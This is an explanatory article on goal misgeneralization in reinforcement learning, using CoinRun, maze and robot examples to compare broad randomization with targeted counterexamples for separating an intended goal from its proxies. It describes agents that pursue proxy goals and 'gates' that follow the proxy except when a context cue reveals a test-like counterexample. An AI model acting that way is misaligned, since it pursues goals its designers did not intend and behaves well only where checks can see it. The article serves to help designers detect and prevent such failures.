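# Broad randomization or targeted counterexamples: designing training environments that separate a goal from its proxies

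## How an agent learns a proxy, and two ways to change its training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An *agent* observes its surroundings and acts, and a number called the *reward* scores the result. The agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. Training runs through many *episodes*, each a single attempt from start to finish, and adjusts the policy slightly towards behaviour that earned more reward. An agent can't train on everything it might later encounter, so it trains on a sample. The *training distribution* describes which environments can appear in that sample and how often each one does.

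The designer rewards the agent for reaching an *intended goal*, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn that goal. The training algorithm compares policies only by the reward they collect in the environments that came up in training. If two policies collect the same reward there, training doesn't favour either one, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. A *proxy* is a goal or rule that differs from the intended goal and earns almost the same reward in training, but leads to different behaviour in other environments. To rule out a proxy, the designer has to include training environments where following it earns less reward. The designer can build a few of these by hand, or randomize the environments so widely that the proxy no longer earns almost as much reward as the intended goal. Either method can still leave the agent with a proxy that is slightly more complicated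 than the one it had before.

### A game with the coin always on the right

The standard example is CoinRun, a small video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The player starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles, which kill the player on contact. The agent gets a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no other reward. The level ends when the player collects the coin, dies, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

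A program generates each CoinRun level from a numbered seed, so there are billions of possible levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) later included CoinRun as one of the 16 games in its benchmark. In that version, the generator varies the backgrounds and artwork, the number and type of platform sections, the locations of crates, and the types and locations of obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. This didn't matter for the benchmark, because the coin was also on the right in the test levels.

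A policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right, jumping over whatever is in the way, earn the same reward on every level the generator can produce. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels like these, with the coin worth 10 points, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

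The reward doesn't explain why the agent learns "go right" rather than "get the coin", so the explanation must lie in which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect successful proxies to rely on simpler features than the intended goal does, or to provide more frequent feedback along the way. Running right plausibly has both advantages, since the agent can do it from the first frame without knowing what a coin looks like.

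### Capable, but after the wrong thing

This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail either this way or through plain incompetence. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. In training, a partner bot that knows the order leads the way. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. If they instead swap the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it through the obstacles and keeps collecting penalties, even though it can observe them. The main reason to treat the two failures separately is that following the wrong partner scores far worse than getting stuck, which would score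 around zero.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization vary slightly. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent gets low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour looks more like that of a goal-pursuing agent than of a mechanism without a goal. They express this as a comparison of two probabilities, but concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside toy worlds. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, so an agent that could not reach a coin on a ledge would not qualify.

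Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists separately as goal misspecification. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores well while doing something unwanted. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with, so the reward isn't at fault and changing it doesn't help.

The concern extends well beyond platform games. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) points out that today's leading AI systems are trained in several stages, some of them specifically to shape the values the system acts on. The same ambiguity arises if a stage rewards the right thing but only includes situations where pursuing a proxy would earn just as much reward.

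### Two ways to break the agreement

A *counterexample environment*, or counterexample, is a training environment in which following the proxy earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In CoinRun, this is a level with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this idea as a "distinguishing level". V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level falls short of the highest possible V by more than a chosen amount C. If every such policy achieves the highest possible V, the level provides no training signal against the proxy.

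Moving the coin does not always separate the goal of reaching it from the proxy of running right. If the coin lies on the ground halfway along a level, an agent that runs right may well bump into it and still get the reward. The coin has to be somewhere that an agent running right would miss it, such as up on a ledge.

The *counterexample share*, α, is the fraction of training environments that are counterexamples. It is zero in ordinary CoinRun, and there are two basic ways to raise it.

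*Targeted counterexamples* correct a suspected proxy directly. If the designer suspects that the agent has learned to run right, they build a few levels with the coin elsewhere and mix them in with the ordinary ones. In CoinRun, even a small share of randomly placed coins helps. The method takes little effort and lets the designer set α directly, but the designer has to guess the proxy first.

In *broad randomization*, the designer draws many features of the environment at random for every episode, usually from continuous ranges. These features might include the position of the coin, the width of the gaps, the strength of gravity and the colour of the sky. Counterexamples arise as a by-product, without the designer starting from any particular proxy. If the coin can land anywhere, a large share of the levels will be counterexamples to "go right", and some will be counterexamples to proxies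 that nobody had thought of.

Someone still has to list the features to vary. Shah and colleagues call anticipating every relevant kind of diversity a core difficulty, because many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone thinking of them as features. They imagine an AI scheduler that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurant tables during it. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout its training, and a designer in 2019 probably wouldn't have thought to list it.

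Broad randomization comes from robotics, where it is called *domain randomization*. Training in simulation is faster and safer than training on a real machine, but simulators never quite match the world, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to Nick Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that features of a simulator should be randomized completely if they have no basis in reality and slightly if they do. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to vision by training an object detector on simulated pictures with random textures, lights, camera positions and stray objects, in the hope that reality would look like "just another variation". Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with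 Dynamics Randomization*, applied it to the physics of a robot arm pushing a puck. They randomized 95 parameters, such as masses, friction and damping, and redrew most of them at the start of each episode. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) counts domain randomization among the field's most widely used methods.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "domain randomization" more loosely, for training on any fixed distribution of levels, including distributions in which the proxy hardly ever fails. By that definition, ordinary CoinRun already has domain randomization. Below, "broad randomization" refers only to training that redraws many features for each episode, over wide ranges.

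### How a repair can fail

Suppose a designer has 950 ordinary CoinRun levels with backgrounds of every colour and adds 50 in which the coin sits on a ledge that the agent misses if it only runs right. The added levels make up 5% of the total, so α is 0.05, and they all happen to have a blue background. Suppose also that the coin is the only round object in these levels (the real game has saw blades, which this example leaves out) and that the agent always reaches whatever it heads for. If each coin is worth 10 points, an agent would earn the following under each of four rules.

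| Rule | Ordinary training level | Blue training counterexample | Training average | New level: coin on ledge, green background | New level: coin on ledge, blue background, a ball nearer than the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, except in levels with a blue background, where you get the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
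| Go to the nearest round object | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Now an agent that simply runs to the right loses half a point per level on average, so training will discourage that behavior. But three rules still earn a perfect score, and only one of them is the intended goal.

"Go right, except in levels with a blue background" is a *gate*, a learned rule that follows or abandons the proxy depending on a context cue. A *context cue* is an observable feature that is irrelevant to the intended goal but may reveal what kind of environment the agent is in. Here the cue is the background colour. In a language model, it could be a stray marker in the prompt, like those that sway a model's choice of tool in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). The gate works because every counterexample is blue. Some ordinary levels are blue too, but the gate still works there because getting the coin is also rewarded in those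 levels.

Training could produce this gate even though it is more complicated than the intended goal. The gate contains everything needed to get the coin, plus a habit of running right and a switch between the two, so training from scratch might favor the simpler rule. But an agent that already runs right loses reward only in the blue levels, so only those levels create pressure to change its behavior. In the other levels, running right still earns full reward. Whether coin-seeking spreads to those levels anyway depends on how the network generalizes, not on the reward.

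*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner where the cheese used to be in others. Features of the maze partly predict which it will do. This is close to a gate, because a single policy has two goals and something in the environment selects between them. The match is loose, though, since the features were distances, mostly to the cheese itself, and those are hardly irrelevant to the goal.

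"Go to the nearest round object" is a *narrower proxy*, a new rule that also fits the counterexamples but is still not the intended goal. Changing the background colour won't expose it, because it fails only when the agent meets a second round object, and none of the 1,000 training levels has one. Such a rule is plausible, since Brown and Young's maze agents tend to go for new objects that share a salient feature with their training goal, shape more than colour. Image classifiers have a related problem called the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses when this happens.

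### What has to vary

"Randomize the environment" can mean varying features that are irrelevant to the goal, such as scenery, crates and obstacle types, or varying the relation between the goal and the proxy, which in CoinRun means moving the coin away from the right-hand end. A designer can easily do only one of these. CoinRun's generator varies irrelevant features extensively, but its varied levels alone did not stop agents from learning to run right. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) gives the split common in robotics, between visual randomization (lighting, textures, backgrounds) and dynamics randomization (masses, friction, contact forces). Neither category includes the goal's location, so the split doesn't prompt designers to vary the relation between goal and proxy.

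Which kind of variation a feature provides depends on the proxy. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their detector could learn to recognize its target only by size and shape. Randomizing colours makes "go to the yellow thing" an unreliable proxy but has no effect on "go right".

Once the training data includes counterexamples, irrelevant variation also serves to keep context cues from marking them. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes u for the factors that should determine the robot's action and v for all the others. It shows that a shortcut through v can arise when the two are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). The robots learn from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the condition carries over. If u is the position of the coin and v is the background colour, the two are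 independent in ordinary CoinRun because the coin never moves. Adding 50 blue levels with the coin on a ledge makes them dependent, which creates the correlation that the gate relies on.

The main worry about targeted counterexamples is that an agent could learn to recognize them by a shared cue. Environments that one person builds for one purpose tend to have things in common, such as a colour, a layout or a level editor's defaults, and any of these could serve as that cue. Broad randomization draws each feature independently, so in principle no single feature identifies the counterexamples. However, it uses training time on variation that may not separate the goal from any proxy, and it protects only against cues that the designer thought to randomize.

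Some cues are easier for an agent to detect than others. It can read a background colour off any single frame, but it would need much more training to detect a faint statistical regularity in the spacing of the platforms. The easily detected cues are the dangerous ones, so the better design is the one that leaves fewer of them for a gate to use, given the same number of designers' hours and training episodes.

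## Calculating whether a context cue gives the counterexamples away

A designer can check a planned set of environments for gates before training any agent. The check requires a list of the planned levels, a list of the cues the agent could observe in them, and a little information theory.

Let D be 1 if a level is a counterexample and 0 if it is an ordinary level, so that D = 1 with probability α. Let C be the value of some context cue, such as the background colour. The *entropy* of D,

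H(D) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂ (1 − α),

measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about the kind of level before looking at it. The *mutual information* I(C;D) is the average amount by which seeing C reduces that uncertainty. It is zero exactly when C and D are independent, and it can't exceed H(D).

### What a gate can earn

Suppose α is 2%, which makes H(D) about 0.14 bits. An agent scores 1 on a level if it collects the full reward and 0 if it collects nothing. Assume that an agent that always follows the proxy scores 1 on every ordinary level and 0 on every counterexample. It then averages 98%, while an agent that pursues the intended goal averages 100%.

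If a signpost appears in every counterexample and in no ordinary level, it removes all uncertainty about D, so I(C;D) = H(D). A gate that follows the proxy unless it detects a signpost then scores 100%, so we can't use reward to distinguish it from the intended goal.

If the signpost instead appears in a random half of the levels of each kind, I(C;D) is zero. A gate's score then depends on which rule it switches to when it abandons the proxy. One possibility is a stopgap, a rule that works only in the counterexamples, such as "jump onto the ledge above the start". But 98% of levels with a signpost are still ordinary, so switching to a stopgap there loses far more than it gains. The same is true for any other independent cue, and no gate that switches to a stopgap can score above 98%.

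A gate might also switch to the intended goal, as the gate on the blue background did. This loses no reward in ordinary levels, so with a signpost in half the levels, the gate scores 99%. It beats the proxy only because the agent pursues the intended goal in half the levels. Pursuing it in the other half too would raise the score to 100%, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to pursue it only in levels with a signpost. To score 100% while still following the proxy somewhere, the gate needs a cue value that occurs in ordinary levels but never in counterexamples, which is possible only if C and D are dependent.

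| Where the signpost appears | I(C;D), in bits | Best score with a stopgap | Score when switching to the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every counterexample, no ordinary level | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Every counterexample, half the ordinary levels | 0.02 | 98% | 100% |
| Half the levels of each kind | 0 | 98% | 99% |

The middle row is the most worrying. The cue carries only a seventh of the information it could, and 96% of the levels with a signpost are ordinary. But the gate that switches to the intended goal gets every counterexample right and still follows the proxy in 49% of the training levels. A low value of I(C;D) is therefore reassuring only if it is very close to zero. The designer should also check the counts for any cue value that is common in the ordinary levels and missing from the counterexamples.

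Those counts should come from the levels the agent will actually train on. If the set is fixed, a gate can use an accidental association between C and D just as well as a deliberate one.

### Why a few environments share so many cues

Designers rarely plant signposts on purpose. Shared cues mostly arise by coincidence, and with few environments coincidences are common.

Suppose there are m cues, each with two possible values, and each counterexample environment gets its values by independent fair coin tosses. All K environments agree on a given cue with probability 2 × (1/2)^K = 2^(1−K), so the expected number of cues on which they all agree is m·2^(1−K). With 20 cues, the expected number is 5 for three environments, 1.25 for five and 0.04 for ten. Each extra environment halves the expected number, so even with 1,000 cues, 16 environments bring it below 0.05.

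K has to count separately designed environments, though. If a designer builds three levels and generates 500 variants of each, any cue the variants inherit from their template is still drawn independently only three times. Repeating the same three levels raises α without removing any shared cue. Treating cues as fair coin tosses is also optimistic for hand-built levels, which tend to resemble one another. If nine in ten of them have the same value of each cue, ten such levels would agree on about 7 of the 20 cues on average, compared with 0.04 for fair coin tosses.

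Under the coin-toss assumption, half of the ordinary levels also have any given cue that all the counterexamples share, so a single cue is an imperfect marker. Several shared cues together mark the counterexamples much better. If the counterexamples share five, only one ordinary level in 32 matches on all of them, and counterexamples make up 40% of the matching levels. With ten shared cues, they make up 95%.

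How much this matters again depends on what the gate switches to. At α = 2%, switching to a stopgap first improves the score with six shared cues, when more than half of the matching levels are counterexamples. A gate that switches to the intended goal can already score 100% with one shared cue. More cues don't raise its score, but they let it follow the proxy in more levels. With five, it can follow the proxy in about 95% of all training levels without losing reward.

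### Combinations outlast single cues

Ten environments will probably leave none of the 20 cues shared, but two cues can each be independent of D and still identify the counterexamples together. For example, the sky and the ground might match in every ordinary level and clash in every counterexample, with each colour equally common in both kinds of level. A designer with 20 cues can run the calculation on all 190 pairs, but will soon have too few levels to count for larger combinations.

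Adding environments rules out combinations of cues slowly, as a simple family of them shows. For any subset of the 20 cues, the number present is either odd or even, a property called *parity*. There are 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own parity. One environment can't rule out any of these parities as a shared cue, and each further environment rules out at most about half of those that remain. After ten environments, at least 2,047 are left. Ruling out all of them takes at least 21 environments, one more than the number of cues.

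The same threshold appears in research on *invariant learning*, which tries to find features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across environments. The best-known method, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), trains a representation of the data on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this method in a model with invariant features and d_e spurious ones, whose correlation with the answer varies by environment. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each environment, the method's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more than d_e environments.

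The proof combines cues that aren't individually shared across environments into one shared cue. It weights the spurious features so that their weighted sum predicts the answer with the same coefficient in every training environment. Each environment adds one condition on the d_e weights, so with at most d_e environments, suitable weights generally exist. The weighted sum then passes the method's invariance test, and the method selects it because it predicts the training data better than the invariant features alone.

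It's unclear how often the worst case occurs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often sufficient in its experiments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives toy examples with two features in which two environments leave two acceptable answers and a third environment rules one out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a sufficient condition that also requires one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, but note that fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

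Zhou and colleagues also argue that the number of environments matters less than how much they differ. If the spurious features relate to the answer in the same way in every environment, no amount of data will identify the invariant features. Once the environments differ along every spurious direction, the data required falls with the square of the size of that difference. Ten counterexamples with slightly different shades of blue are therefore much less useful than ten with unrelated backgrounds.

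Better algorithms can reduce the number of environments needed. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, split the environments into small groups and use each group in turn to discard features whose distribution isn't stable. A misleading combination that looks stable in one group is unlikely to look stable in the next. In their model, the number of environments then only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. But they also show that ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, can fail whenever environments don't outnumber spurious dimensions. Standard reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary training, since it maximizes average reward and doesn't use environment labels.

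*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) proves a more general bound. The number of randomly sampled environments needed is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. Large neural networks are very flexible, so for them the bound is large and not much help. The guarantee also covers only new environments from the same source as the training ones, so it offers no protection if that source never produces a green counterexample.

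For nonlinear models, counting environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to one of the training environments, but also uses the spurious features everywhere else. It is almost indistinguishable from the intended classifier on the training data, but misclassifies nearly every input in a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. The classifier is a gate whose cue is closeness to the training environments. The construction shows that such a solution exists and scores well, but not that a network would learn it.

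### Variety within each group doesn't remove the information

The shared cues so far have been coincidences, which adding more environments can remove. A systematic difference between the ordinary levels and the counterexamples is harder to remove. Xing and colleagues analysed this problem for robot datasets that combine separately collected parts, after finding robots that relied on the camera viewpoint rather than the instruction.

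Their model has two equally large groups of data. As before, u is a factor that should determine the action and v is one that should not. The two are independent within each group. Suppose the groups share no values of u or v. Then v identifies which group an episode comes from, which gives exactly one bit of information about u because the groups are equally likely. Within a group, v gives no further information about u, so I(u;v) = 1 bit.

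To compare datasets, Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the two factors:

Ī(u,v) = 2I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Write u₁ and u₂ for the factor in each group. When the groups don't overlap, H(u) is the average of H(u₁) and H(u₂) plus one bit for the choice of group, and the same holds for v. Let C_diversity be the sum H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = C_diversity/2 + 2, and substituting gives

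Ī(u,v) = 4 / (C_diversity + 4).

If each group has a single object position and a single viewpoint, C_diversity is 0 and the normalized value is 1. If each group has 32 equally common positions and 32 equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 5 bits and the normalized value drops to 0.17. The numerator is the same in both cases, because a policy that can sort the viewpoints into the two groups still gains one full bit about the position. The normalized value falls only because the added variation makes the denominator larger.

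Only overlap reduces the raw information. For groups that may overlap, Xing and colleagues define C_interleave by taking every value that occurs in both groups and adding up its probabilities in the two groups, for u and v together. It runs from 0 with no overlap to 4 with complete overlap, and they give the bound

Ī(u,v) ≤ 1 − C_diversity / (C_diversity + 4 − C_interleave).

With C_diversity at 20, raising C_interleave from 0 to 2 lowers the bound from 0.17 to 0.09, and complete overlap lowers it to zero.

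However, the proof only works if the shared values are equally common in both groups, which the proposition doesn't state. Suppose u and v each have two values, which occur 90% and 10% of the time in one group and 10% and 90% of the time in the other. The overlap is complete, so the bound is zero, but the mutual information is 0.32 bits. The proportions of green and blue counterexamples therefore have to match those in the ordinary levels, and including a few green ones among the blue is not enough.

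When the proportions do match, the bound is looser than necessary. If a fraction s_u of each group's data has shared values of u, and a fraction s_v has shared values of v, the mutual information is exactly (1 − s_u)(1 − s_v) bits. It is zero if the groups overlap completely in either factor.

This helps a designer of counterexamples, who can work with only one of them. Let u be the coin's position and v the cue, and let the two groups be the ordinary levels and the counterexamples. The groups aren't equally large, so at α = 2% the information at stake is 0.14 bits rather than 1. They can't overlap in u, because a level is a counterexample only if its coin is in a different position. But if v has the same distribution in both groups, it carries no information about D, however different the coin positions are.

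### Available cues and cheap cues

A cue is *available* to a gate if it carries information about D. Mutual information measures this, but it doesn't measure how much training the agent needs before it can use the cue. In a fixed set of levels, for example, the exact arrangement of pixels identifies each level and therefore D, so it carries the full H(D) bits, but a gate that relied on it might have to memorize every counterexample. Variety within groups matters because it increases the training needed to use a cue, even though the cue remains available.

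Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use "availability" to mean ease of extraction, which is close to the opposite of learning cost as defined here. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), they generated data with two features and varied how well each predicted the answer and how easy it was to extract. When one feature matched the answer 90% of the time and the other matched it only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, the networks relied on the higher-amplitude feature more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and purely linear ones showed little of it. An image classifier also relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one was more predictive. The first cues to check are therefore those that take up most of the screen, such as the sky or the floor.

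Xing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a linear model. At the start of training, the size of the update to a factor's weight depends on the factor's covariance with the target. Moving the two groups' values of a cue further apart, with everything else fixed, increases that update roughly in proportion. A network will probably learn the difference between a bright blue and a bright red background sooner than the difference between two barely distinguishable shades of blue, even though the first pair gives no more information about D.

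*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) measures a rule's predictive value and the difficulty of learning it on a single scale, in bits. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data. Writing down a rule takes a fixed number of bits, and each example takes more bits for whatever the rule fails to predict. When there is little data, the learner favors simple rules. As the data grows, the bits spent on errors add up and the learner moves to a more accurate rule.

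As an illustration with made-up description lengths, suppose the learner has to predict where the coin is, and the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the proxy. With α at 2%, the proxy uses 0.14 extra bits per level, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 levels. Now add a gate that needs 100 extra bits for a stopgap and 20 for a single marker. It overtakes the proxy after about 850 levels, and the intended rule never catches up, because both fit the data perfectly and the gate is 880 bits shorter. But if the counterexamples carry 50 unrelated markers that together still reveal D perfectly, the gate needs 1,000 bits to list them all, on top of the 100 for the stopgap, and the intended rule is shorter again.

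Marty and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. Each image also had a colour that correlated with the answer and a small watermark from a bank of patterns specific to its environment. A larger bank made the watermark harder to learn but no less informative. The networks switched between features in the order the compression theory predicted. The theory also implies an upper limit on useful data, because with enough examples a network will learn even a hard-to-learn cue if it improves on the intended rule's predictions. That shouldn't happen when the intended goal already earns the full reward, but it could when luck or noise keeps the reward below the maximum.

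How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Parities are a standard example of a feature that is perfectly informative but hard to learn. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and simpler fully connected networks on parities of different sizes. The Transformers handled noise better but had trouble learning the larger parities, even when these predicted the answer perfectly and there was plenty of data. The fully connected networks kept improving with more data. Many of the 2,047 combinations that survive ten environments are therefore probably too hard to learn in practice, though not necessarily the same ones for every architecture.

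Memorization shows why it is risky to rely too much on an unwanted solution being hard to learn. With few counterexamples, there isn't much to memorize. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear classifier whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature that is easier to learn, and random details unique to each example. The classifier ends up relying on the core feature when the random details are absent, but with enough of them it keeps relying on the spurious feature and uses the details to memorize the exceptions. Training accuracy approaches 100% in both cases, but in the second, the classifier's answers on new examples follow the spurious feature almost every time.

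*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains a network's choice between features by how many examples it would still have to memorize. If it uses the spurious feature, it has to memorize only the minority of examples that contradict that feature, which may be fewer than it would have to memorize using a noisy core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorization of minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons.

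These results are for classifiers, but designers of training environments face a similar risk. Twenty hand-built counterexamples in a fixed set of 1,000 levels may fail even if they share no cue, because the agent can learn each one as a separate exception. Generating a new level for every episode makes this much harder, since a memorized detail is useless if it never comes up again.

The designer can account for how hard a cue is to learn by replacing mutual information with a measure that allows for limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines one that counts only the information a chosen family of models can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase with processing, as when a network turns raw pixels into a recognizable object. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of how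 much structure a computationally limited observer can extract from data. By that measure, a file of random keys contains almost nothing to learn, despite its high entropy.

### Cues that nobody listed

These calculations cover only the cues a designer lists. The designer might test the background, the crates and the obstacles but miss that every counterexample starts with the player a few pixels further left.

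Training a small classifier to tell counterexamples from ordinary levels can reveal some cues the list left out. The designer has to hide the coin first, or the classifier will use its position. If the classifier still does better than guessing, some cue remains, but even if it doesn't, there may be cues that a larger network could find.

It is safer to build the counterexamples so that unlisted cues can't differ between the two kinds of level. If the same generator makes both kinds and only the coin's position changes, everything else has the same distribution in both, including cues nobody thought of. But moving the coin can force other changes. Putting the coin on a ledge requires a ledge, and if ledges are rarer in the ordinary levels, the ledge itself becomes a cue. The generator would have to add empty ledges to the ordinary levels so that ledges are equally common in both.

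## Choosing counterexamples and deciding how many to add

Targeted counterexamples start from a guess about what the agent has learned. The designer names the suspected proxy, builds environments in which it fails, decides what share of training those environments should make up, and checks what else they have in common. The repair can take very little effort if the guess is right, but the rest of the work may be wasted if it is wrong.

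### Naming the proxy

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that needed no new data. A robot arm learned from demonstrations to take a target book off a shelf. It had to pull the book vertically if another book lay on top, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. In tests in front of that background, the robot succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall. The researchers removed half of the demonstrations, targeting the horizontal pulls in front of white, and retrained the robot. It then succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%).

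The proxy was "pull horizontally if the background is white", and vertical pulls in front of white were the counterexamples. The training data already contained some, so removing ordinary demonstrations was enough to raise their share. Twenty-five attempts is a small sample, but the improvement is too large to plausibly be luck. Every test used the white background, so the results don't show whether the robot still favoured the wrong motion in front of the other colour.

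To choose which demonstrations to remove, Agia and colleagues ran the trained robot and scored each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the robot more likely to take the actions seen in failed attempts. Nobody has to guess the proxy, but someone still has to look at the low-scoring demonstrations and work out what they have in common before building new counterexamples.

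An earlier method, tested on the same task, trained classifiers to distinguish the situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was the wrong diagnosis. This mistake is easy to make because pulling horizontally only causes a failure when there is a book on top. A designer who responded by adding more stacked books in front of the other background would have made the real problem worse.

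Designers can often test whether a model relies on a suspected proxy before they create new counterexamples. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) does this with examples already in the training data. Suppose a designer suspects that a classifier treats the word "refund" as a sign of a complaint. *UNMASK* checks how often the classifier mislabels non-complaints as complaints, and keeps the hypothesis only if this happens significantly more often when the text contains "refund".

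Ordinary CoinRun has no levels like this, because the coin is always on the right, so the designer has to build a few just for testing. Langosco and colleagues built test levels with a permeable end wall to separate two possible proxies, "move right" and "move to the wall at the end of the level". An agent that had learned the second proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but theirs kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

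However, the training algorithm also produces a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the agent's learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies. If a designer can't tell which of two proxies an agent has learned, it makes sense to choose counterexamples that break both. A coin on a ledge halfway along the level does this, whereas removing the end wall and leaving the coin on the right would only break "move to the wall".

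An explanation for a model's error needs testing even if it convinces a human reviewer. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts behind GPT-4o's errors on questions about images, such as inferring rain from an umbrella despite visible sunlight. GPT-4o suggested explanations for its own errors, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 explanations for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

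### Building levels where the proxy fails

A level can look different without being a counterexample to the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a distinguishing level is quite broad, because it requires only one of the policies that are optimal for the proxy to lose more than C. The others might lose nothing.

In one of their own environments, a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy is to go to the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. Suppose walls completely cut off the corner and the cheese is elsewhere. No policy can reach the corner, so every policy does equally well on the proxy, including ones that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, but we can't predict what an agent with this proxy would do there. It might wander around, find the cheese by accident and still get the reward.

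Random generation also produces some levels that don't work as counterexamples. In about 7% of the mazes from the program that made the counterexamples, the mouse has no path to the cheese. Every policy gets zero reward on these mazes, so they don't discourage the proxy. In other mazes, the cheese ends up in the corner by chance. A nominal α of 10% is therefore slightly below 10% in practice.

The simplest safeguard is to run the current agent in each planned counterexample level and record how far its reward falls below the best possible. The designer can then leave out any level where the shortfall is small or zero. The size of the shortfall in the remaining levels affects how many of them training needs.

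### Setting the share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a condition under which the share α is too small. They scale the rewards so that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and assume only that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. By their Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training might find is optimal for the proxy after deployment. If a fraction β of deployment levels are counterexamples, this policy falls short of the best possible return there by more than βC.

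The proof constructs such a policy. In ordinary levels it does what is best for both the goal and the proxy, so it loses nothing. In counterexamples it follows the proxy and loses at most 1 in each. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, so if α ≤ ε, the policy is close enough to optimal for training to accept it.

The share of counterexamples needed also depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in each one. If it loses L per counterexample, the average loss is αL, and the proxy stays within ε of optimal until α exceeds ε/L. With ε at 1%, counterexamples in which the agent loses its whole reward need to make up more than 1% of training. If it loses only a fifth of the reward in each, they need to make up more than 5%.

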